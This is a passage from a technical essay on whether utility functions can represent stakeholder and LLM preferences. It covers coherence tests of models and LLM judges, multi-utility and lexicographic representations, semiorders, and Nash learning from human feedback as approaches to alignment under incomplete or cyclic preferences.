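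To test transitivity, the researchers checked whether a model that preferred a to b and b to c also preferred a to c. Random choices would pass this test half the time. The models passed between 85.7% and 100% of the time, and four of them never failed. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest score, preferring c to a in about one in seven cases.

Their scores for the other two conditions of Debreu's theorem need careful interpretation. "Completeness" is the probability that a model answers with one of the offered letters. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.758 because it often began its answer with something else, so the score reflects its output format rather than whether it can compare the portfolios.

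All 12 models scored 1.000 for continuity. Buchanan and Foster acknowledge that finitely many comparisons cannot establish continuity, so they instead took options with a ≻ b ≻ c, moved in steps from c to a, and checked whether the comparison with b changed direction. The safety officer could pass this test despite having a preference that is not continuous, because the officer's choice also changes direction. A person with a continuous preference could fail if the change came after the last step tested.

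The models' preferences were less stable in strength than in order. When Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both others, the odds of a model choosing one of the original two over the other changed. On their scale, 1 means no change, and the average scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B. A score of 0.122 on a single comparison means that the odds changed by a factor of about 15. Since Bradley–Terry utilities depend on these odds, an ordinal utility may describe a model whose odds change in this way when a cardinal one does not.

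Ford and colleagues found similar trouble with cardinal utilities. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, short descriptions of a person's preferences about flights, apartments or hotels. They then asked either for the most this person would pay for an item or for what price change would make one offer exactly as good as another.

Suppose room X costs $200 and room Y costs $250, and a model estimates that the person would pay at most $260 for X and $330 for Y. Then X is worth $60 more than its price and Y is worth $80 more, so the two offers would tie if the price of Y rose by $20. If the model is asked directly what change in Y's price would make the offers tie, and its output is a $10 cut, the two methods favour different rooms.

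Each model answered 300 questions 15 times. Ford and colleagues divided the questions into nine groups and found the dollar utilities that best fitted the average answers in each group. For five models, the remaining errors in every group were too large to be due to chance. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, this was true in four groups. This doesn't show that Qwen was more consistent, because noisier answers make real inconsistencies harder to detect. Its errors for hotels were also the largest of any model's.

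| Measure | Range across the six models |
|---|---|
| Average error for flights and apartments, relative to price | 1.6–6.1% |
| Average error for hotels, relative to price | 18.9–44.9% |
| Direct and indirect estimates differed significantly | 41.7–87.5% of 48 comparisons |
| The two estimates clearly favoured opposite offers | 2.1–12.5% of 48 comparisons |

These results are evidence against a single utility measured in dollars, which is a stronger assumption than Debreu's. The test is based on the assumption that an offer's utility is the item's value minus its price. If saving a dollar matters more to the person in one room than in the other, even the opposite answers about X and Y could fit a continuous utility function over rooms and prices together. But a system that estimates utilities by asking models for prices depends on the stronger assumption.

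In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for probabilities and a decision in four areas of medical diagnosis. They then estimated how heavily each kind of error would have to be weighted to best explain the decisions. For example, treating a patient whenever the chance of disease exceeds 20% makes sense if missing the disease is four times as bad as treating a healthy person. Many models showed some internal coherence, but they were often poor at describing the weights their decisions implied, or at adopting weights that a user specified.

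### Do order and wording create the coherence?

Averaging over both orders can hide how much a model's answer depends on which option comes first. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports 9,312 judgements from four families of open-weight models. Swapping the order of the two responses reversed the verdict in 55.4% of cases. Random noise alone would not explain this rate, because a judge that picks a given response with probability p in either order, independently each time, reverses its verdict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2.

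Whole rankings can change too. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), five models made trade-offs between moral principles. In 26 of 30 sets, reversing the order of presentation changed either the ranking or whether the choices violated the conditions for a ranking. In one set from the model Grok, a principle fell from first place to second-last.

Mazeika and colleagues reply that models choose by position when they are indifferent. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging over both orders counts "always A" as an even split, and the utilities fitted this way predicted new answers much better.

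The car example supports this reading, and so do Buchanan and Foster's results, where position mattered most when portfolios were the same or nearly so. The better predictions are weaker evidence, because the fitted model has no term for position. Averaging would therefore improve its predictions whether the effect of position came from indifference or bias. An even split could also mean either a tie or an inability to compare the options. Offering $3,100 instead of $3,000 could test this. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders, and that answer always meant a tie, then $3,000 and $3,100 would have to be equally good.

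Mazeika and colleagues checked the effect of wording by repeating their questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasings and labels, and with long passages of unrelated software text. The utilities from these versions were highly correlated for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so it is unlikely that one particular wording created the overall ranking. But because the outcomes were as different as a kayak and an asteroid, the correlations could remain high even if similar outcomes often changed places in the ranking.

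Order and wording do not explain all the incoherence either, since Chawla and colleagues found violations with both held fixed.

### Why a coherent judge can misreport a stakeholder

A judge that always prefers the longer response has complete and transitive preferences, so it passes every test of coherence. But if the pharmacist ranks A ≻ B ≻ C and C is the longest response, the judge puts C first. Three responses can be ranked in six ways without ties, and a utility function can represent each ranking, so testing for coherence cannot identify the pharmacist's ranking.

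*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small LLM judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's. Adding judges does not necessarily help. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in chatbot responses, people and models marked one of two responses as better or called a tie. A majority vote of eight models matched about half of the human labels, and a single model trained on human preferences did slightly better.

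Some errors are compatible with coherent preferences. Awuni and colleagues found that judges favoured responses from their own model family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. A judge that adds a fixed bonus to the utility of such responses would show this bias without any cycles in its preferences.

A coherent judge may also represent some stakeholders and not others. In the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B had one ranking, which favoured children and pregnant women. It resembled the ranking that accounted for 59% of people's choices (correlation 0.68). Another 26% of people's choices followed a ranking that favoured people of high status, such as doctors and executives. Anyone who used this model in place of the whole group would miss that disagreement.

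Judges can also report preferences that a stakeholder has not expressed. If a patient ranks four services A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D, her ranking doesn't determine whether she prefers A and D together to B and C together. If the services' values add up, utilities of 9, 3, 2 and 1 favour the first pair, while 4, 3, 2 and 0 favour the second. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two models on questions about bundles that a person's ranking left open. The models almost never said that these questions could not be decided, although they correctly answered every matched question that the ranking did settle. A developer who saw only their answers would conclude that the person's preference was complete.

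Training a model to match a simulated group has the same weakness. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose like a simulated citizens' assembly, in which Llama 3.3 70B answered each question as six invented citizens with profiles based on US census data. Training raised the model's agreement with the assembly's majority votes from 73.2% to 90.6%. This shows that training can change a model's preferences, but no actual citizens ranked the outcomes.

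Ford and colleagues propose putting the same questions about prices to the people whose preferences the models are given. That would show which kind of question, if either, recovers what people want, and whether people answer more consistently than the models do.

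## What can be used when one utility function does not fit a stakeholder?

A stakeholder may have no utility function, in which case more careful questions cannot reveal one. She may put one value strictly before another, overlook small differences, choose in cycles or be unable to compare some options. Mathematicians can represent all of these patterns, but each representation lacks something that a single number per option provides. Some critics of current alignment methods also doubt that a system should aim to satisfy preferences.

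### The case against a single number

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls most alignment research "preferentist", because it models people as maximising a utility or reward function and tries to build systems that satisfy their preferences. The paper objects that a utility function assumes people can always weigh their values against each other. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may have no preference between the two and still not consider them equally good, which the paper calls a preferential gap. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites two experiments in which about half of the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference do not allow.

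In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018), Eckersley argues that because values can conflict, a system that makes high-stakes decisions should not rank all outcomes from best to worst if it has several objectives that cannot be reduced to one another.

A second objection is that satisfying someone's preferences may not be good for her. Li notes that people can be misinformed and can adapt their preferences to bad circumstances. A patient may rank a vaccine last because she wrongly believes it is dangerous. Another may no longer want home care because he has gone without it for years. Both patients can have complete, transitive and continuous preferences. Each would then have a utility function by Debreu's theorem, but a system that maximised that function could still serve the patient badly.

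Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also call preference a "thin" concept, because it shows which option is better but not why. They contrast it with "thick" concepts such as health or humour, which both describe and evaluate an option. A nurse may prefer one leaflet to another because it is shorter or because it lists the side effects. Either reason would explain her choice, but the two could lead to different choices when she sees a third leaflet.

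Some of this criticism applies only to rewards that a system adds up step by step. Such rewards cannot easily express the value of keeping a promise, because whether an action keeps a promise depends on what happened earlier. A utility function over whole histories can express it, but there are so many of these functions that a person's choices barely narrow down which one she has. If a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges, she may like apples more than oranges, or she may assign a utility of 1 to exactly this sequence of purchases and 0 to every other.

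### Utility as a modelling device

Defenders of utility functions can reply that these functions are only modelling devices. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) describes the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a way to encode a person's preferences over uncountably many lotteries using one number per outcome. Such an encoding does not imply that the person calculates utilities or that utilities cause her choices.

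Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept part of this reply. They regard utility functions as approximations at best, but useful because they are compact. A utility function for 1,000 responses needs 1,000 numbers, while a list of all pairwise comparisons needs 499,500 entries and is little help in judging the next response.

The reply answers the objection about reasons as long as a system only has to reproduce choices among options that the person has already compared. For new options, her reasons matter again. The reply does not remove preferential gaps, because a single utility function ranks every pair of options, including pairs she cannot rank. The function may still be a good enough approximation if there are few gaps, or if little depends on them. The reply does not help at all with misinformed or adapted preferences, because an accurate model of a mistaken preference leads to the same mistake.

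Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose keeping values separate by modelling human decisions in three stages. First, a person evaluates the options by each value, such as honesty or helpfulness. Then she combines these evaluations into a preference where she can, and leaves other pairs of options unranked. Finally, she uses this preference, which may be incomplete, to decide.

Another proposal is that, instead of satisfying preferences, a system should follow standards that suit its social role and that stakeholders have agreed on. Such standards could prevent a chatbot from acting on a patient's mistaken belief about vaccines. But a standard must still guide the choice between responses. If a hospital's standard ranks every pair of responses consistently, it is a weak order on a countable set of texts, so it has a utility function. If the standard leaves some pairs unranked, the developers face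 the same problem as with an incomplete preference.

### Several utility functions at once

Suppose an older patient compares three places to live by the independence and safety they offer. Her own home with an alarm, A, scores (3, 1). A care home, B, scores (1, 3). A temporary flat, C, scores (0, 0). She prefers one place to another if it is better in one respect and no worse in the other, but she cannot weigh independence against safety.

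A set of functions is a multi-utility representation of a preference if x ≿ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every function u in the set. For this patient, two functions are enough, one for each score.

| Pair | Independence | Safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 3 > 0 | 1 > 0 | A ≻ C |
| B and C | 1 > 0 | 3 > 0 | B ≻ C |
| A and B | 3 > 1 | 1 < 3 | Unranked |

*Characterization of the existence of semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations* (2020) points out that a multi-utility representation fully describes the preference, including which pairs of options it leaves unranked. The sum of the two scores loses this information, because it gives A and B 4 points each, as if they tied. If they did tie, any small improvement to A would make the patient prefer it to B, but raising A's independence to 3.1 would not.

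The functions can also belong to different people. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets an incomplete preference as the unanimous view of several agents, each with a continuous utility function of Debreu's kind. A family that recommends a move only when every member agrees would have such a preference.

Multi-utility also explains Fishburn's example of the funds, in which someone prefers $955 to $950 but cannot rank $1,080 against either. Suppose she is certain that each dollar below the ideal $1,000 subtracts one point, but thinks that each dollar above it could subtract anything from half a point to a full point. Then $955 loses 45 points, $950 loses 50, and $1,080 loses between 40 and 80. The two extremes give two utility functions. Both rank $955 above $950, but the half-point function ranks $1,080 above both amounts and the full-point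 function ranks it below both.

### Choosing between unranked options

A system with the patient's two functions can rule out C but has no basis for choosing between A and B. It could ask her, pick at random or leave her where she is. Eckersley considers what a system can do when its objective leaves options unranked, and finds no ideal answer.

Developers can get a complete ranking by adding the functions with positive weights. The resulting choice is never worse than another available option, but the weights decide between A and B, and the patient's preference doesn't determine the weights. Weighting can also exclude a compromise. Suppose a fourth place, D, has scores (1.5, 1.5), which leave it unranked against both A and B. If independence has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, D always scores 1.5, while A scores 1 + 2w and B scores 3 − 2w. The scores of A and B add up to 4, so at least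 one of them is 2 or more, and D never comes first.

A system that maximises only one of the functions can choose a worse option. If it maximises independence alone, for example, it may choose (3, 1) over (3, 2), because both score 3 for independence. A Richter–Peleg multi-utility prevents this, because every function in it rises with every strict improvement. For A, B and C, we can use 2 × independence + safety, which gives 7, 5 and 0, and independence + 2 × safety, which gives 5, 7 and 0.

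Unranked pairs can also let a system make the patient worse off over several decisions. It might move her from A to B, and then from B to a home that scores (2.9, 1). Neither move contradicts her preference, but the final home is worse than A. The system can avoid this by keeping a record of the options it has given up and never choosing one that is worse than any of them.

Conflicting ethical requirements are still hard to satisfy when some comparisons are left open. Suppose three requirements are that X is better than Y, Y is better than Z, and Z is better than X. No complete ranking can meet all three. An incomplete ranking cannot meet the first two and leave the third open either, because by transitivity X is then better than Z, which contradicts the third requirement. Eckersley's theorem therefore implies that at least two of the requirements must remain uncertain.

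A set of utility functions can give more guidance when the options include lotteries. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for incomplete preferences. If the outcomes form a compact metric space (for example, a closed and bounded set of score lists) and the other standard axioms hold, there is a set of utility functions such that, for any lotteries L and M, L ≿ M exactly when every function in the set gives L at least as high an expected utility as M. If the patient's two scores form such a set, a coin toss between A and B has expected scores of (2, 2), so she prefers the toss to D, although she cannot rank A or B alone against D.

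### When does a multi-utility representation exist?

Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, found the requirements for representing a preference by a set of utility functions "surprisingly weak" unless the set has to be finite. If the functions need not be continuous, it is enough that the preference is transitive and ranks every option at least as good as itself. One set that works has a function u_z for every option z, with u_z(x) = 1 if x ≿ z and u_z(x) = 0 otherwise. If x ≿ y, then by transitivity x ≿ z whenever y ≿ z, so u_z(x) ≥ u_z(y) for every z. If x ≿ y fails, then u_y(x) = 0 but u_y(y) = 1, so u_y ranks x below y.

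Even the safety officer, whose lexicographic ranking has no utility function, therefore has a multi-utility representation, but it must contain uncountably many functions. If a list u₁, u₂, u₃, ... were enough, we could rescale the functions to lie between 0 and 1 and add them with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The sum would rise with every strict improvement, and because the officer's ranking is complete, it would be a utility function.

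If all the functions are continuous, and xₙ ≿ yₙ for every n in two sequences that converge to x and y, then x ≿ y. When the options are lists of finitely many scores, any transitive preference that meets this condition and ranks every option at least as good as itself can be represented by a set of continuous utility functions. The condition replaces Debreu's continuity condition when the preference is incomplete.

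Finite sets of functions are harder to guarantee. Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, represented preferences by a vector of utilities, which ranks one option above another only if no component is lower and at least one is higher. His results require a preference that is, in a sense, not too incomplete. Evren and Ok's result on finite sets of semicontinuous functions assumes a second countable space and a nearly complete preference, meaning that only a limited number of options can all be unranked against each other. *A topological study for the existence of lower-semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utilities* (2024) withdraws a counterexample to this result that some of the same researchers once suggested, because one of the sets that should be closed is not. They now believe the theorem is correct.

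However, near-completeness is not necessary. If independence and safety can take any value from 0 to 3, the infinitely many homes with scores (t, 3 − t) are all unranked against each other, but the two scores still represent the patient's preference.

*Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) describes all the admissible utility functions at once. It treats the change from C to A as an object, [A] − [C], that we can add to other changes. These changes form what Aryal calls the ledger group, in which a change between two tied options is zero. An admissible utility function never gives a favourable change a negative value.

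For the older patient, a function with values a, b and c for A, B and C is admissible if a ≥ c and b ≥ c. If we set c = 0, the admissible values fill the quadrant a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0. Every point in the quadrant is a sum of non-negative multiples of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so those two functions are enough to represent her preference. If she later decides that A is at least as good as B, the added inequality a ≥ b halves the quadrant. Aryal proves that, with finitely many options, the admissible functions all agree on exactly those comparisons that follow from the recorded ones by transitivity. A computer can check whether they agree on a comparison by solving linear inequalities.

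Some of his other claims are wrong. He suggests that the method can handle intransitive preferences, but a cycle requires a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ a, so every admissible function gives all three options the same value. He also claims that αx₁ + βx₂ respects the lexicographic order for all positive α and β. But with α = β = 1, (0, 5) gets a higher value than (1, 0), although the lexicographic order ranks (1, 0) first.

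### Vectors for strict priorities

The safety officer can compare every pair of responses, so a partial ranking would lose information. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, represented such preferences by lexicographically ordered vectors. The officer's vector for each response is (safety, helpfulness).

Because Chipman's result makes no assumptions about what the options are, the vectors may need infinitely many components. He also gave a topological condition, the Axiom of Substitution, which implies that one component is enough, in which case utility is an ordinary real number.

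Lexicographic vectors give a complete ranking, which best-of-n sampling can use directly. But the second component matters only when responses tie on the first, and ties become rare as measurements get finer. Suppose a system generates 64 responses, and each safety score is equally likely to be any of 0, 0.01, ..., 1. About 72% of the time, one response is safer than all the others, so helpfulness doesn't affect the choice. With three decimal places, this happens about 97% of the time. If the third decimal is mostly measurement error, the choice among the safest few responses often depends on chance rather than on safety or helpfulness.

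Penalised training needs a single reward, so it cannot use the vectors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention the common alternative of maximising one value while keeping another within a fixed range. This suits the ward manager, who only requires safety to reach a pass mark. The officer would object, because this method ignores differences in safety above the mark.

A stakeholder may have both strict priorities and preferential gaps. For lotteries, *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* (2017) combines the two approaches. In effect, it uses several lexicographic utilities and ranks one lottery above another only when the utilities agree.

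### Differences too small to notice

Suppose a patient prefers shorter leaflets but does not notice differences of a minute or less. Leaflets P, Q and R take 5, 4.4 and 3.8 minutes to read. She is indifferent between P and Q, and between Q and R, but prefers R to P. No ordinary utility function represents her preference, because her indifference is not transitive.

A threshold can solve this problem. If u is minus the reading time in minutes, then x ≺ y exactly when u(x) + 1 < u(y). Duncan Luce brought preferences of this kind, called semiorders, into economics in 1956, though Estevan credits the idea to an earlier work by Norbert Wiener. A relation ≺ is a semiorder if x ≺ y rules out y ≺ x and two further conditions hold:

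- If x ≺ y and z ≺ t, then x ≺ t or z ≺ y.
- If x ≺ y and y ≺ z, then every option w satisfies x ≺ w or w ≺ z.

The second condition holds for the leaflets because two noticeable steps span more than two minutes, so no leaflet can be within a minute of both ends.

Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 that every semiorder on a finite set has a threshold representation. Infinite sets need further conditions. For example, no option y can be better than every option in an endless sequence x₁ ≺ x₂ ≺ x₃ ≺ ..., because each step adds more than 1 to the utility, and u(y) would have to be infinite. Someone who always prefers the larger of two numbers from 0 to 1, however small the difference, therefore has no threshold representation, even though they have an ordinary utility function.

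Continuity is also harder to obtain. Debreu's gap lemma removes bad gaps by stretching and shrinking distances between utilities, but this can change which differences exceed the threshold. Estevan notes that a suitable transformation does not always exist. He proves a version of the lemma for semiorders that have no infinite rising or falling sequences of strict preferences and that meet several conditions necessary for any continuous threshold representation.

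Semiorders cannot represent conflicts between values. In the example of the funds, suppose the person also prefers $950 to $945 and still cannot rank $1,080 against any of the three smaller amounts. These preferences break the second condition, which requires $1,080 to rank above $945 or below $955.

Interval-valued utilities, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest for preferential gaps, are more flexible. They give each option a range of values and rank x above y only if x's whole range lies above y's. A semiorder is the special case in which all ranges have the same length. A long range for $1,080 could overlap the ranges for all three smaller amounts. But if she also prefers $1,075 to $1,080, and cannot rank either against $955 or $950, she breaks the first condition, which interval-valued utilities must also satisfy. The two functions for the cost of excess dollars still represent her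 preference.

Under a threshold representation, the acceptable choices are all the options within one unit of the best. A system that needs a full ranking can compare options indirectly. For example, if R beats P and Q does not, then R ranks above Q. These comparisons never conflict, because an option with a higher u does at least as well against every third option.

However, the system can no longer assume that a series of unnoticed changes makes no difference. If a developer adds 50 seconds to a leaflet's reading time in each of six updates, the patient notices none of the changes, but the final version takes five minutes longer to read. Comparing each version with the original as well as the previous one would reveal the change.

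### Preferences that form cycles

*Utility representation of an incomplete and nontransitive preference relation* (2016), by Nishimura and Ok, uses several sets of functions instead of one function. x ≿ y exactly when, in at least one of the sets, every function assigns x a value at least as high as y's. Every continuous preference on a compact metric space has such a representation with continuous functions, even if the preference is incomplete and intransitive, as long as every option is at least as good as itself.

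The majority preference of the pharmacist, the nurse and the patient, which forms a Condorcet cycle, is an example. Each pair of people has one set, containing their two utility functions. Then x ≿ y exactly when both people in some pair rank x at least as high as y, which means that at least two of the three people do. The representation reproduces the cycle, but it cannot identify a best response because there is none.

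A pairwise preference model takes two responses, x and y, and estimates the probability P(x, y) that a randomly chosen person prefers x to y, without assigning a utility to either response. Liu and colleagues describe Nash learning from human feedback, a method that Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed for training language models with these estimates. The win rate of one policy against another is the average of P(x, y) when the first policy generates x and the second generates y. The method looks for a policy whose lowest win rate against any policy is as high as possible. In practice, two language models train against each other, each with the same kind of penalty as in RLHF.

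Without the penalties, the best policy wins at least 50% of the time against every other policy. If both players use it, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can do better by switching.

Suppose response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. A policy that always gives the same response wins only a third of the time against one of the other responses. A policy that gives each response a third of the time has a win rate of (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 1/2 against each response, and therefore against every policy. Reward-based training does worse. The fitted Bradley–Terry rewards are equal, so penalised training leaves the reference policy unchanged. If that policy gives A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each, always giving C beats the reference policy about 64% of the time.

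The probabilities are usually unequal. The next table shows the percentage of people who prefer the response in the row to the one in the column.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 55 | 30 |
| B | 45 | 50 | 60 |
| C | 70 | 40 | 50 |

The equilibrium policy gives A with probability 2/7, B with probability 4/7 and C with probability 1/7. Its win rate against A, for example, is (2 × 50 + 4 × 45 + 1 × 70)/7 = 50%, and it also wins half the time against B and C. In a cycle of three, the probability of each response is proportional to the majority's lead between the other two. B is the most likely because C's lead over A is the largest.

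A reward model fitted to the same comparisons, with every pair compared equally often, ranks C first because C has the highest average win rate against the other two. C's average is 55%, B's is 52.5% and A's is 42.5%. Best-of-n sampling with this reward returns C whenever it is among the generated responses, even though 60% of people prefer B to C. Nash learning gives C least often, even though C's win over A is the largest in any pair. The two methods use the same data differently, and the data do not show that either is wrong.

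Liu and colleagues prove that, if no pair is exactly tied, the equilibrium policy always gives the same response if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. Without a Condorcet winner, it uses at least three responses. It cannot use exactly two, because one would beat the other, and the policy would do better against its opponent by always giving the one that wins.

They see this variety as a way to preserve minority preferences, since reward-based training without a penalty tends to settle on a single response. But the variety comes from cycles in the group's preferences, so it does not guarantee that minority preferences are preserved. If 51% of people rank x first and 49% rank y first, x is a Condorcet winner, so the policy never gives y.

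Nash learning does not rank individual responses, so it gives developers no score for rejecting bad ones. In the equal cycle, two thirds of people would prefer a different response to the one they receive. Randomising to balance majorities may be acceptable when people ask for opinions, but a patient who asks twice whether two medicines are safe together should not get conflicting answers.
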